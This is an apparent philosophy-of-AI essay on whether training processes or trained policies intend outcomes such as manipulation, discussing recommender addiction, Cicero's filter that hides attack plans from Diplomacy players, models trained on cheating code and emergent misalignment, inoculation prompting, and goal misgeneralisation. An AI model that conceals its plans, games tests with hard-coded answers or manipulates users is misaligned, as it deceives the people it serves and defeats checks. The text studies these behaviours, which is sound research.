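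The definition correctly classifies side effects of training as unintended. Suppose the viewer will lose sleep whatever the recommender shows. The reward still depends on whether she watches, so training runs exactly as before, and by the definition the training process did not intend the lost sleep.

If the viewer had the craving that addictive clips produce regardless of what she saw, she would watch anything, and the reward would again be constant. But this would be equally true if training had happened to produce the helpful policy, which causes no craving. We therefore also have to require, as Ward and colleagues do, that the trained policy actually causes the outcome. We can also test what happens when addictive clips cause no craving during training. If the recommender then learns to show her drama, the craving was part of why it originally learned to show addictive clips.

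### Where two policies do equally well

The helpful policy and the addictive policy both earn a reward of 1, so Ward and colleagues' definition gives no reason to prefer either. Training can still favor one. Suppose the recommender starts by showing the drama fan comedy with probability 0.4, drama with 0.2 and addictive clips with 0.4. The average reward is 0.6. The score for drama rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08, and the score for addictive clips rises by 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16. Addictive clips gain more than drama because the recommender was already more likely to show them.

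Addictive content can come to score higher even from an equal start if the network uses some of the same weights for all viewers. Suppose each score has a general part, which applies to everyone, and a part that applies only to viewers with a particular taste. Addictive clips keep everyone watching, so their general part rises by 1/9 for either kind of viewer. The general part for drama rises by 1/9 with drama fans but falls by 2/9 with comedy fans, so on average it falls by 1/18. The taste-specific parts don't offset this gap, because for a drama fan those for drama and addictive clips rise equally. The recommender therefore leans towards addictive content, although one that had learned everyone's taste would earn just as much reward. This leaning comes from how the network is built, so it is part of the network's inductive bias.

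The recommender shows addictive clips instead of the drama the viewer wanted because of the starting weights in the first case and the shared weights in the second. Neither is the kind of reason that the definitions of intention require. But an accusation of manipulation needs such a reason for showing the clips instead of the drama, because the helpful recommender also gets people to watch.

Kenton and colleagues assume that agents rank policies in a fixed order and always choose the first of any that are equally good. Otherwise, an agent might switch policies for no reason, and the method would mistake this for adaptation. But a real training run may well end with a different policy if the engineers change only the random seed. A researcher who wanted to apply the retraining test would therefore have to retrain many times, with and without the guarantee, and compare the two distributions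 of results. The theory also assumes that agents respond optimally to every change. Training that ends at a local optimum doesn't, so even the training process is only approximately an agent.

### Intention as an exploited incentive

The test handles the earlier problem cases well. Nobody trained the network with random weights, so there was no training to have intentions. The system that chose weight-loss videos at random, in order to explore, would have shown them whether or not the girl watched longer, so training didn't intend them on the first evening. It may have intended later ones, once the reward had made them more likely. The recommender that learned from people on slow connections to favour short clips would have learned the same thing even if short clips weren't habit-forming, so training didn't intend the habit.

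Under the retraining test, "intention" means little more than "incentive". Carroll and colleagues distinguished the two partly because a system may never learn to exploit an incentive. The test preserves that distinction, but the intentions it identifies are just incentives that training managed to exploit. Ashton's conditions, drawn from criminal law, require the agent to foresee the result when it acts. An exploited incentive involves no foresight, only a history of some clips earning more than others.

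This may be enough for an engineer who wants to know whether the behaviour will go away if she changes the reward and retrains. Kenton and colleagues use their method for this purpose when they criticise the proposal in *Agent Incentives* to reward a recommender for predicted clicks. According to the proposal's diagram, this reward removes the incentive to change users' opinions. But the engineers may have built the click predictor from past users' behaviour. In that case, if people had reacted differently to posts, the predictor would be different, and so would the policy trained on it. Training would then still adapt to how posts change people's opinions. Whether it does so depends on where the predictor came from, which the diagram doesn't show.

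### Text prediction has no audience

Most language models start with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss has no term for a reader, and the network's predictions can't affect the rest of the passage, because someone has already written it.

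We can apply the retraining test to the model's effect on what readers believe. If we guaranteed that readers would believe everything the model writes, or none of it, the loss would stay the same at every step, so training would produce the same network. Pretraining therefore intends nothing about what readers believe, and at most intends that the model's predictions match the training text.

A pretrained model can write a convincing phishing email because its training data includes some that scammers wrote. The scammers, not the training process, chose the wording because it fooled people. If intention belongs to the training process alone, a purely pretrained model can't deceive or manipulate anyone, however misleading its text. This position is coherent, but it is awkward for anyone who has to protect people from such emails.

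Selecting the data can restore the intention. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view, selecting replies that were both persuasive and toxic. The loss still concerned only the text. But suppose such a filter keeps replies because they changed someone's mind. If every reply had been certain to change someone's mind, the filter would have kept different ones, and the model would have learned from those instead. The training process then adapts to an effect on readers, provided that we count the filter as part of it. Later stages that reward a model for approval from raters or users include people's reactions in the reward itself.

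### Where does the training process end?

Kenton and colleagues use the example of a thermometer to show that what counts as a decision or a utility (the goal) depends on which variables the modeller includes. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. If the model includes all three, the blueprint counts as the decision and correct readings as the goal. If it leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself counts as the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If it leaves out the readings, producing that kind of thermometer counts as the designer's goal. Kenton and colleagues accept all three descriptions.

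Even within a training run, the number of agents depends on how detailed the causal model is. In a common design, one part of the system (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts the reward for each. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies both as agents. The actor tries to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. In a less detailed model, the two are a single agent that pursues reward.

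Kuaishou's recommender OneRec-Think shows how much it matters where we draw the outer boundary of the training process. Neither its loss nor its reward includes watch time, so if watch time were guaranteed to be the same for every version of the system, retraining on the same logs would produce the same network. But the engineers judge the system by watch time, so with that guarantee they might release a different version. The company's whole process therefore aims at watch time, even though the part that adjusts the weights does not.

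Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, draws the boundary as widely as possible and concludes that all the intentions inside it are human. He distinguishes a goal, which a reward or loss function encodes, from an intention, which is someone's act of choosing and endorsing that goal. People choose the objective, the data, the prompts and the setting the system runs in, and they decide whether to correct it afterwards. Even next-token prediction is a proxy that someone chose. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose manufacturer designs it without choosing how any throw will land. Systems that game their reward, or learn a different goal from the one that training rewarded, are not exceptions for him, because their behaviour still results from human choices. The only exception would be a system that replaced its own objective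 with goals that owed nothing to human input, and he says that none exists.

This is attractive as an account of liability. Hilbert says that nobody needs to have intended the particular output to be liable for it. But definitions of manipulation require an intention about the effect on the person. If a man intentionally opens a window and a wasp flies in and stings someone, the sting can be traced to an intentional act, but he didn't intend it. Similarly, engineers who chose to reward watch time may have had no idea that the system would produce cravings. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that it is "nonsense to pretend that you do not intend" the means to your chosen end. That seems right about means that people knowingly take. In this case gradient descent found the means, and the engineers may have learned of it later from a newspaper. If they then leave the system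 running, the argument that they intend the cravings gets much stronger.

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) also look to the designers for intent. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, they propose risk levels for research on deceptive systems. They adopt a definition of deception from Francis Ward and co-authors, which requires that the deceiver intentionally cause the target's decision. They count an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture.

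Cicero, one of Starace and colleagues' own cases, fits badly with the view that intent means the designers' intent. Cicero is an AI player that Meta built for the negotiation game Diplomacy. When it plans to attack another player, a filter rejects messages that would reveal the plan, so the player receives friendly messages while Cicero prepares the attack. It played 40 games against 82 people without telling them that it was an AI. Starace and colleagues class it as deceptive because of what it causes people to accept, whatever its makers intended to build. They also say that deception was not the design goal, since Meta's team trained the dialogue model on truthful messages and wanted it to be largely honest. On that view of intent, Cicero seems to lack the intent to deceive.

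They could reply that somebody designed the filter, presumably because players who reveal their attacks tend to lose. But then concealment was part of the design after all. A designer's overall aim can differ from the reason for one component, and a definition that assesses intent "at the design level" has to specify which one counts.

### Joining the policy to its past

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) look for a middle position on model-free agents, which act without predicting what will follow. People also often act from habit, without deliberating, and many philosophers count habitual actions as intentional.

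Ashton and Franklin try out a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, in which someone intends an outcome if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. In a trained agent, the reward function takes the place of wanting, and experience provides something like the belief, because training made the action more probable when it led to reward. But they wonder whether this stretches the idea of belief too far, since the agent has no model from which it could tell that the outcome is possible.

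Duff also suggests asking whether the agent would see its action as a failure if the outcome didn't happen. Ashton and Franklin think this test might work for agents with a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Suppose a recommender estimates that a teenager will stay on the app for 50 more minutes, and she closes it after two. During training, the 48-minute shortfall changes the weights, which is at least a little like disappointment. In many designs, however, the recommender uses the value function only during training.

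They suggest that a model-free agent may be intentional only when considered together with its training environment. They add that courts should judge intent by whatever the actor used to form its strategy, which here means the training data or the simulator that generated it. A recommender built to maximise engagement might then intend to change its users' preferences if that is a necessary means to the engagement it achieves, although someone else would have to do the causal analysis to show this.

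This is good advice for investigators, who often can't tell what a policy is for without seeing what it learned from. It is less convincing as an account of what has the intention. The policy is what acts on the teenager, and its training environment may have been a simulation that someone deleted last year. It is hard to see how adding that environment to the policy gives the policy an aim it otherwise lacks.

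### Hearts have functions too

Philosophers of biology have a similar theory. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. According to Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), pumping is the heart's function because it led natural selection to preserve hearts. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the distinction with a child's toy that lets only the smallest balls fall to the bottom. If the smallest balls are all green, green balls will collect there, but the toy selects them for their size, not their colour. Similarly, training selected short clips for how fast they load, not for the habits they form.

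The theory also explains how something can have a function it fails to perform. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, although that is what they are for. Similarly, a clip can have the function of keeping the teenager watching even if it bores her.

But no one concludes that evolution intended hearts to pump. Natural selection explains apparent purpose without assuming that anyone had that purpose. If training is like natural selection, it gives functions to a recommender's behaviors, but we need a further argument to call those functions intentions. Millikan herself uses evolutionary history to explain what an organism's internal representations are for, and any intentions belong to the organism.

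A further question is exactly what the function is. A frog snaps at flies, but also at other small dark things that move past it. Millikan takes the signal in its brain to be about food, while Neander takes it to be about small, dark, moving things. A recommender that learns from logged viewing time raises the same question, because the logged time also grows when a viewer falls asleep with the app running. The retraining test gives the strange answer that training always aims at the reward signal in the end, and at watching only as a means to it. This is because learning stops if we guarantee the number in the log, whatever the viewer is doing.

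### Training for one thing, learning another

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that we shouldn't expect trained networks to aim for reward. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, but the resulting network need not represent reward or want it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. The presses strengthen the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later discovers the button, those habits give it no particular reason to press the button.

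Turner's argument does not affect Kenton and colleagues' claim, since a training process can pursue reward even if the network it produces pursues something else or nothing. It does count against Ashton and Franklin's claim that reinforcement learning agents have aims because they have a reward function. The engineers could delete the reward function on the day of release without changing any recommendations. A network may also learn to pursue something that only accompanied the reward during training. For example, a game-playing agent trained to collect a coin at the end of each level learned to head for the end of the level.

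Several experiments from 2025 separate what training favours from what the network learns by keeping the trained answers fixed and changing the instructions that precede them. Wichers and colleagues collected solutions to short Python problems that all cheat by returning a fixed value, which passes the single test shown in the problem but fails on other inputs. They trained a small language model, Qwen 2 7B, to imitate these solutions, using as the prompt either the problem alone or the problem with a request for code that works only on the test shown. They then tested the models without the request, over five training runs.

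The models that had seen the request during training cheated less and solved more problems correctly than those that hadn't. With two of the four wordings of the request, they did better than the model had before training, although every solution they were trained to imitate was a cheat. Four unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come simply from using different prompts in training and testing.

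In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Trained without the added line, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the line to only the Spanish examples, it reliably answered in French.

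Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour behaves worse in general, for example by expressing anti-human views. Training on code with undisclosed security holes can cause it, as can training on cheating at tasks. They found that even strange tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, can cause it. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the general misalignment in all three cases, but the models kept the narrow habit. For the insecure code, a control prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors didn't help.

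They tentatively suggest that the prompt makes the examples less surprising, so training has less to change. The formula for the loss shows how this could work. The push on the score of the correct token is 1 − *p*. If a cheating answer has probability 0.01 without the prompt and 0.9 with it, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1. At a probability of 1, the push would be zero and the network would not change, as with the recommender whose viewer always watches.

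Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. Prompts that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training generally suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. But none of their prompts made Qwen 2 cheat before training, and the prompts still worked on it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise reports that such prompts often fail to elicit the trait they name. Small changes in wording can also matter a great deal. In a test of sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues' method lost much of its effect when they replaced "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if".

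The models in these experiments learned by imitating fixed answers, without rewards. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic report a similar pattern in training with rewards in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to other misaligned behaviour.

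The cheating code shows the difficulty for the training-process view most clearly. In both of Wichers and colleagues' conditions, training favoured the same solutions because reproducing them lowered the loss. Yet one network mostly cheats when people want working code, and the other does so less. A defender could say that the two conditions favour different policies, "cheat" in one and "cheat when asked" in the other, but a network that always cheats would have the same loss on the second set of examples as one that cheats only when asked.

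What a network has already learned seems to help determine how a request to cheat during training affects it. The request doesn't remove the ability to cheat, and *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) finds that anyone who explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour can still get it. The request affects what the network associates the behaviour with. Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a model made-up associations, such as that "Alice" always answers in capitals. A prompt that relied on such an association worked as an inoculation only if the model had already learned it. The second round of training could therefore use the same prompt and answers and still leave two networks with different habits. If the intention belonged to that round, we would have to judge both networks the same way.

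## Does a trained policy with fixed weights adapt as an intending agent would?

If the same training can produce two networks with different habits, perhaps the intention lies in the habits rather than in the training. We would then look for it in how the trained network behaves when circumstances change. Ward and colleagues base their second definition of intention on this idea. It uses only behaviour, whereas their first definition used the agent's own causal model and utility function, which are hard to examine in a real system.

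### Intention without beliefs or utilities

Ward and colleagues represent a system as a policy oracle, Γ, which maps each intervention on the environment to the policy the system would then follow. Let M be a causal model of the environment as it really is, so that Γ(M) is the policy π the system actually follows. Now guarantee some of what π brings about: in the settings **W**, the variables **Y** take the values they have under π, whatever the system does. The system behaviourally intends to cause an outcome if, for some **Y** that includes the outcome and some **W** that includes the actual setting,

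Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M; **Y** as under π in **W**)

and no smaller **Y** or **W** would make the policy change.

This is still the test that Alice passes when she stops watering plants that will grow anyway, but it now uses an observed change of policy instead of a comparison of expected utilities. We therefore don't need to know what she values. We also don't need to choose a reference set, because the alternative is whatever policy the system switches to.

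The new definition works better than the earlier inequality for the network with random weights that happens to show everyone addictive clips. That network would follow the same policy whatever we guaranteed, so by the new definition it has no behavioural intentions. The definition may be too generous in other cases, since Ward and colleagues concede that it may ascribe intentions to any system that adapts at all. They think it is more appropriate the better we can model the system as a rational agent.

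### When the two definitions agree

Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural and subjective intention coincide under two conditions. The policy oracle must be robustly optimal, meaning that its policy maximises expected utility under every intervention. It must also choose a policy π over an alternative π̂ only if π yields strictly more expected utility.

The proof relies on the fact that guaranteeing what π would have brought about anyway leaves π's expected utility unchanged. Suppose the system drops π for π̂ once we guarantee **Y** in **W**. If it had no subjective intention, π would have strictly higher expected utility than π̂ even with the guarantee in place, so an optimal system would have kept π. Since the system dropped π, it must have had the intention.

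This step fails if the system isn't robustly optimal. Such a system might change its policy because the altered environment confuses it or because it reacts to an irrelevant feature of the change. It would then appear to have an intention that it lacks.

Now suppose the system does have the subjective intention. With the guarantee in place, π̂ is worth at least as much as π. If π̂ is worth more, an optimal system will switch to it, and an observer will see the change. A system that isn't optimal may keep following π out of habit, and the observer will miss the intention. If the two policies are worth the same, even an optimal system could keep following π. The second condition rules this out by requiring the system to give up π when it no longer gains anything from following it.

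Ties matter in the recommender example. If the user is certain to watch in the drama setting, "always comedy" only matches the addictive policy, whose expected utility of 1 is the maximum. Since no alternative can beat the addictive policy, the recommender could keep showing addictive clips under every guarantee and still be robustly optimal. Alice is different because watering takes effort that she would rather save. A recommender that loses no utility by showing an addictive clip has no such reason to stop.

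The second condition also assumes that the system has a default policy. In the proof, Ward and colleagues treat π̂ as a baseline from which the system departs only to gain something. A recommender that shows addictive clips meets the condition if the default is "always comedy", but violates it if the default is the helpful policy, because that policy also earns 1 and the recommender gains nothing by leaving it. The behavioural definition therefore still needs a reference set, in the form of a chosen default, although it seemed to have made one unnecessary.

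### Can a frozen network adapt?

For Kenton and colleagues, a frozen policy generally isn't an agent, because it can't adapt. If the policy is the whole input-output function, Γ returns the same policy under every intervention, so no frozen network has any behavioural intentions. Yet Ward and colleagues apply their definition to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They argue that it is approximately a robustly optimal policy oracle, because it adapts to what is in its prompt across tasks as different as programming, translation and general knowledge.

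The two papers draw the line between policy and input in different places. A language model with fixed weights computes some function *f* of everything in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. We can split that text into a report *r* about the circumstances and a message *m* that calls for a reply. For an intervention *I*, let *r*(*I*) be the report that describes it. Then we can define

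Γ(*I*) = *f*(*r*(*I*), ·)

which is a rule for answering messages, given that report. Different reports yield different rules, although no weight has changed. Under this division GPT-4 adapts. If we treat the report as one more observation, GPT-4 follows a single policy and doesn't adapt.

We face the same choice when we describe people. We could describe Alice by a single function from everything she might see or hear to what she would then do, and under that description she never changes her policy either. So fixed weights don't settle whether a trained policy adapts as an intending agent would. Whether the report stands for a change in the world matters more.

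In Ward and colleagues' diagram of a chat, the prompt comes before the model's reply, and the human's response comes after it. To guarantee the human's response, we would have to change the rule that produces it. A tester who adds a sentence to the prompt changes only what the model observes and can leave that rule as it is.

In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse's cheese is usually on the right. Suppose the mouse can read, and someone puts up a sign saying that the cheese is now usually on the left. If the cheese has moved, a mouse that goes left has adapted to a change in its world. If the sign is false, going left cuts the mouse's chance of getting the cheese by more than half. An observer who sees only the mouse and the sign can't tell these cases apart. Likewise, the altered prompt counts as an intervention on the world only if we take it as a true report of one.

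A false report can still reveal an intention. If we falsely tell Alice that a neighbour has already watered her plants, and she puts down the watering can, we learn why she was holding it, because we assume she believed us. To draw the same conclusion about a language model, we have to assume that it took the sentence as true and used it to work out what its reply would achieve. The behavioural definition was supposed to avoid such assumptions about the system's beliefs.

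Kenton and colleagues say that humans reliably count as agents because they usually change their behaviour when they learn that their actions have different consequences, and that natural language makes it easy to tell them about those consequences. On this account, a language model that used such information in the same way could also count as an agent.

### Running past the coin

Ward and colleagues first try their definition on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play it from pixels. During training, the character started at the left and the coin, worth 10 points, was always at the far right next to a wall. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, the network reliably reached the coin. When the researchers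 then moved the coin to random reachable places, the network still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained policy stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

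A character that runs past coins will sometimes bump into one, so showing that the network ignores them requires a control. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, ten random seeds and 1,000 test episodes per seed. Their network scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible. Langosco and colleagues found that their network missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard network got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, a gap that could simply reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The coin therefore had at most a weak influence on the networks' behavior. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh and Nguyen found signs that such an agent's internal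 state doesn't represent the coin at all.

Shah and colleagues also trained a network on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20%. It learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the first network didn't intend to get the coin, because it carried on to the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it. They conclude that the network with the more varied training did intend to get it. To be certain about the first network, they would have to check every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which isn't feasible. The experiment shows only that the coin alone wasn't a sufficient reason for running to the end.

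The verdicts are plausible, but the experiment differs slightly from the test in the definition. Moving a coin makes it easier or harder to get, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will have it whatever it does. The experiment tests whether the agent follows the coin, whereas Alice's test is whether the agent stops trying once it is certain to have the coin. We could test that by giving the agent the coin at the start and letting it play on. But in Langosco and colleagues' training, every episode ended when the agent reached the coin, so the network never experienced already having one, and whatever it did next might just be confusion.

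It is also unclear what goal the first network had. When Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going right in all 114 cases. If the network had been trying to reach the wall, the character should have stopped there or come back. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different things. "Move right" describes the behaviour well, but it could describe either a goal or a habit.

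An experiment by Shah and colleagues comes closer to Alice's test, although they didn't design it for that purpose. An agent moves around a grid with apples, monsters and shields. It gains a point for each apple and loses one for colliding with a monster. Shields earn no points directly, but if the agent has one when a monster hits it, both the monster and the shield disappear. A sensible agent collects shields while there are monsters, then apples once the monsters are gone.

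Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which there were almost always monsters left, and others trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps. All were then tested for 200 steps. By the later part of the test, the agents had often destroyed every monster and were no longer in danger. The agents trained on longer episodes then picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random, while those trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

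By Alice's test, the agents trained longer had collected shields for protection, since they stopped pursuing them once they were safe. The others had collected shields at least partly for some other reason. Both groups had received the same rewards, and an observer would have had trouble telling the groups apart during the first 25 steps.

A language model failed a similar test. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it typically asked something like "What's 6?" It already had everything it needed to answer, so it wasn't asking to find something out.

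In all these cases the weights were fixed during the test. When the last monster disappeared, the agent that had trained longer didn't acquire a new policy. It applied the same function from grids to moves to a grid without monsters. On a strict reading of the definition, it never adapted. The experiments are informative only if we accept that a fixed policy can show its intentions through the actions it takes in different circumstances. The circumstances did change within the game, so the test didn't rely on a sentence saying that they had.

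### Telling GPT-4 that the outcome is certain

For GPT-4, the circumstances are whatever the prompt describes. Ward and colleagues compare its replies to a scenario before and after adding a sentence that guarantees some outcome. They count a change in the reply's meaning as a change of policy, and acknowledge that replies can depend on subtle features of a prompt. They present only one exchange for each case, all with a 2023 model, so their results don't show how often GPT-4 would have answered the same way or how later models would answer.

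In one scenario, a user thinks he is having a heart attack and asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call emergency services and not to treat himself. When he adds that an ambulance is on the way, it advises him to chew an aspirin unless he is allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to cause him to seek medical help, because it changed its advice once help was certain.

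In another, they instruct GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asks what to have for breakfast, it hints at a long yellow fruit. If the user suggests a banana in his first message, it just agrees that this is a great choice. If he suggests an apple instead, it approves and then goes on hinting. So by the definition, it intended to make him say "banana" but not "apple".

They also tell GPT-4 that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hints at monkeys, then moves on to bananas once the user has said "monkey". The definition therefore counts the user's saying "monkey" as an intended means.

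The apple is the most useful part of the demonstration because it works as a control, showing that GPT-4 doesn't change course whenever the user names a fruit. The ambulance scenario has no such control. We don't know what GPT-4 would have said if the user had mentioned an ambulance that wasn't coming for him, or had given some other sign that he was taking the matter seriously. GPT-4 might have learned that advice about aspirin usually follows a call to the emergency services, without working out what its own reply would achieve.

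The test goes wrong, or at least becomes hard to interpret, when a user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text containing dangerous instructions. GPT-4 translates the text, but refuses when the user adds that he already knows how to do what it describes, and names it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach him how to do this, because it refused once he was certain to know.

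On one of the two interpretations that Ward and colleagues offer, GPT-4 didn't recognise what the instructions were for until the user told it, so it didn't intend to inform the user about anything dangerous. Similarly, a man who runs over a pedestrian without knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle doesn't intend to run over his uncle. On this interpretation, the test gives the wrong result because it uses the observers' causal model, which differs from GPT-4's.

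On the other interpretation, GPT-4 knew all along what the text was about. OpenAI trained it to be both helpful and harmless, and the extra sentence shifted the balance between the two. In that case, GPT-4 may have intended to inform the user when it translated the text, and the definition gives the right answer.

The verdict can stand under the second interpretation, but the test doesn't support it. If the added sentence changed what GPT-4 was pursuing, the refusal isn't evidence about whether GPT-4 translated the text for the sake of the user's knowledge. Under both interpretations, the sentence did something besides guaranteeing an outcome. It would help to add a control like the apple, in which the tester names the subject but has the user say that he does *not* know how to do it. If GPT-4 still refuses, the guarantee had nothing to do with the refusal.

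The refusal is also the wrong kind of change to show intention. If someone translates a text so that you will know what it says, and then learns that you already know, she might tell you that you don't need a translation, but she has no reason to say that she can't help. The definition counts any change of policy, provided that **Y** and **W** are minimal. The kind of change doesn't matter for a robustly optimal system, because it would only change to a policy that was at least as good, but it does matter for GPT-4.

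### Measures that come in degrees

Because real systems meet the theorem's conditions only approximately, several researchers have replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a number. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a goal predicts what a system does. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that this helps us predict its behaviour.

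Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, starts from a candidate utility function. For each level of success that a policy could reach, they find the most random policy that reaches it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal itself. For a single decision, these policies have the form

π_β(*d* | *s*) ∝ exp(β · EU(*d* | *s*))

where β says how strongly the choice *d* depends on its expected utility in situation *s*. They choose the β that best predicts the real policy, and compare the prediction with guessing at random among the *n* options:

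MEG(π) = max over β of E[log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

For example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction gives the cheese's side a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing averages −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location.

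We can apply the formula to the recommender that chooses between comedy, drama and addictive clips. We use one utility function that rewards watching and another that rewards the craving only addictive clips produce.

| Policy | Score for watching | Score for craving |
|---|---|---|
| Always addictive | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| The genre she wants | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Always comedy | 0.06 | 0.41 |

The addictive and helpful policies get the same score for watching. Two of the three options always make her watch, so someone who knew only that the recommender wanted her to watch would still have to guess between them. For craving, the addictive policy gets the maximum score of log 3 because the craving predicts every choice it makes. The other two policies score 0.41 because they reliably avoid the craving.

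These numbers measure a difference between addictive and helpful content that matters for manipulation. But the random network that always shows addictive clips has the same policy and scores, as does a recommender that learned to show such clips for an unrelated reason, such as how fast they load. A goal can therefore predict a behaviour perfectly without being the reason for it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions in which they observe the system, and suggest that interventions like Kenton and colleagues' might separate true goals from those that merely fit the behaviour.

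In tests of the measure in small grid worlds, an agent walked along a cliff towards a goal square while the wind pushed it towards the edge. Scores fell towards zero as the agent acted more randomly. Scores for the reward also fell when the goal area was larger, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. The measure depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would tell us little.

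The intention quotient is a similar idea for legal and moral responsibility. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) defines it for an agent that moves between states, partly by chance and partly by its own actions. An investigator names the states the agent is suspected of trying to reach. At any point, the quotient measures how close the agent's policy is to the best policy for reaching them. A quotient above an upper threshold is evidence that the agent was acting intentionally towards those states, and one below a lower threshold is evidence that it wasn't.

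Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, pairs the quotient with a measure of agency. If a self-driving car is already skidding and can do little to change whether it hits a pedestrian, its policy at that moment provides too little evidence either way. The investigator then has to generate similar situations in which the car could have made a difference and examine the policy there.

This is a practical way to examine a policy after an accident, and it doesn't require the policy to adapt. But it can't distinguish an aim from a side effect. If addictive clips are the best way to keep a teenager watching and also the best way to deprive her of sleep, the recommender gets the same high quotient for both. Alice's test has its difficulties, but it was meant to make this distinction.

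For language models, a goal usually comes with the prompt, and we can ask how hard the model tries to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the best result it could get with the abilities it has. If random towers average 14 cm, a model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds towers of 17 cm, its score is 0.75. A clumsy model can score 1 if it does as well as it can.

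To estimate R*, they first tested each ability separately. In one task, the model had to choose two of up to five blocks and stack them into the tallest possible tower. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was noisy. They asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully in the full task. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the environment randomly changed its moves or interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia.

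They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1 and may have reached it, given the uncertainty.

This counts against treating such models as robustly optimal, at least for the goal in the prompt. Someone could reply that they were optimal for a different goal that also gave weight to finishing quickly. The theorem would then apply, but the intentions would follow from an unstated goal, which an observer would have to identify.

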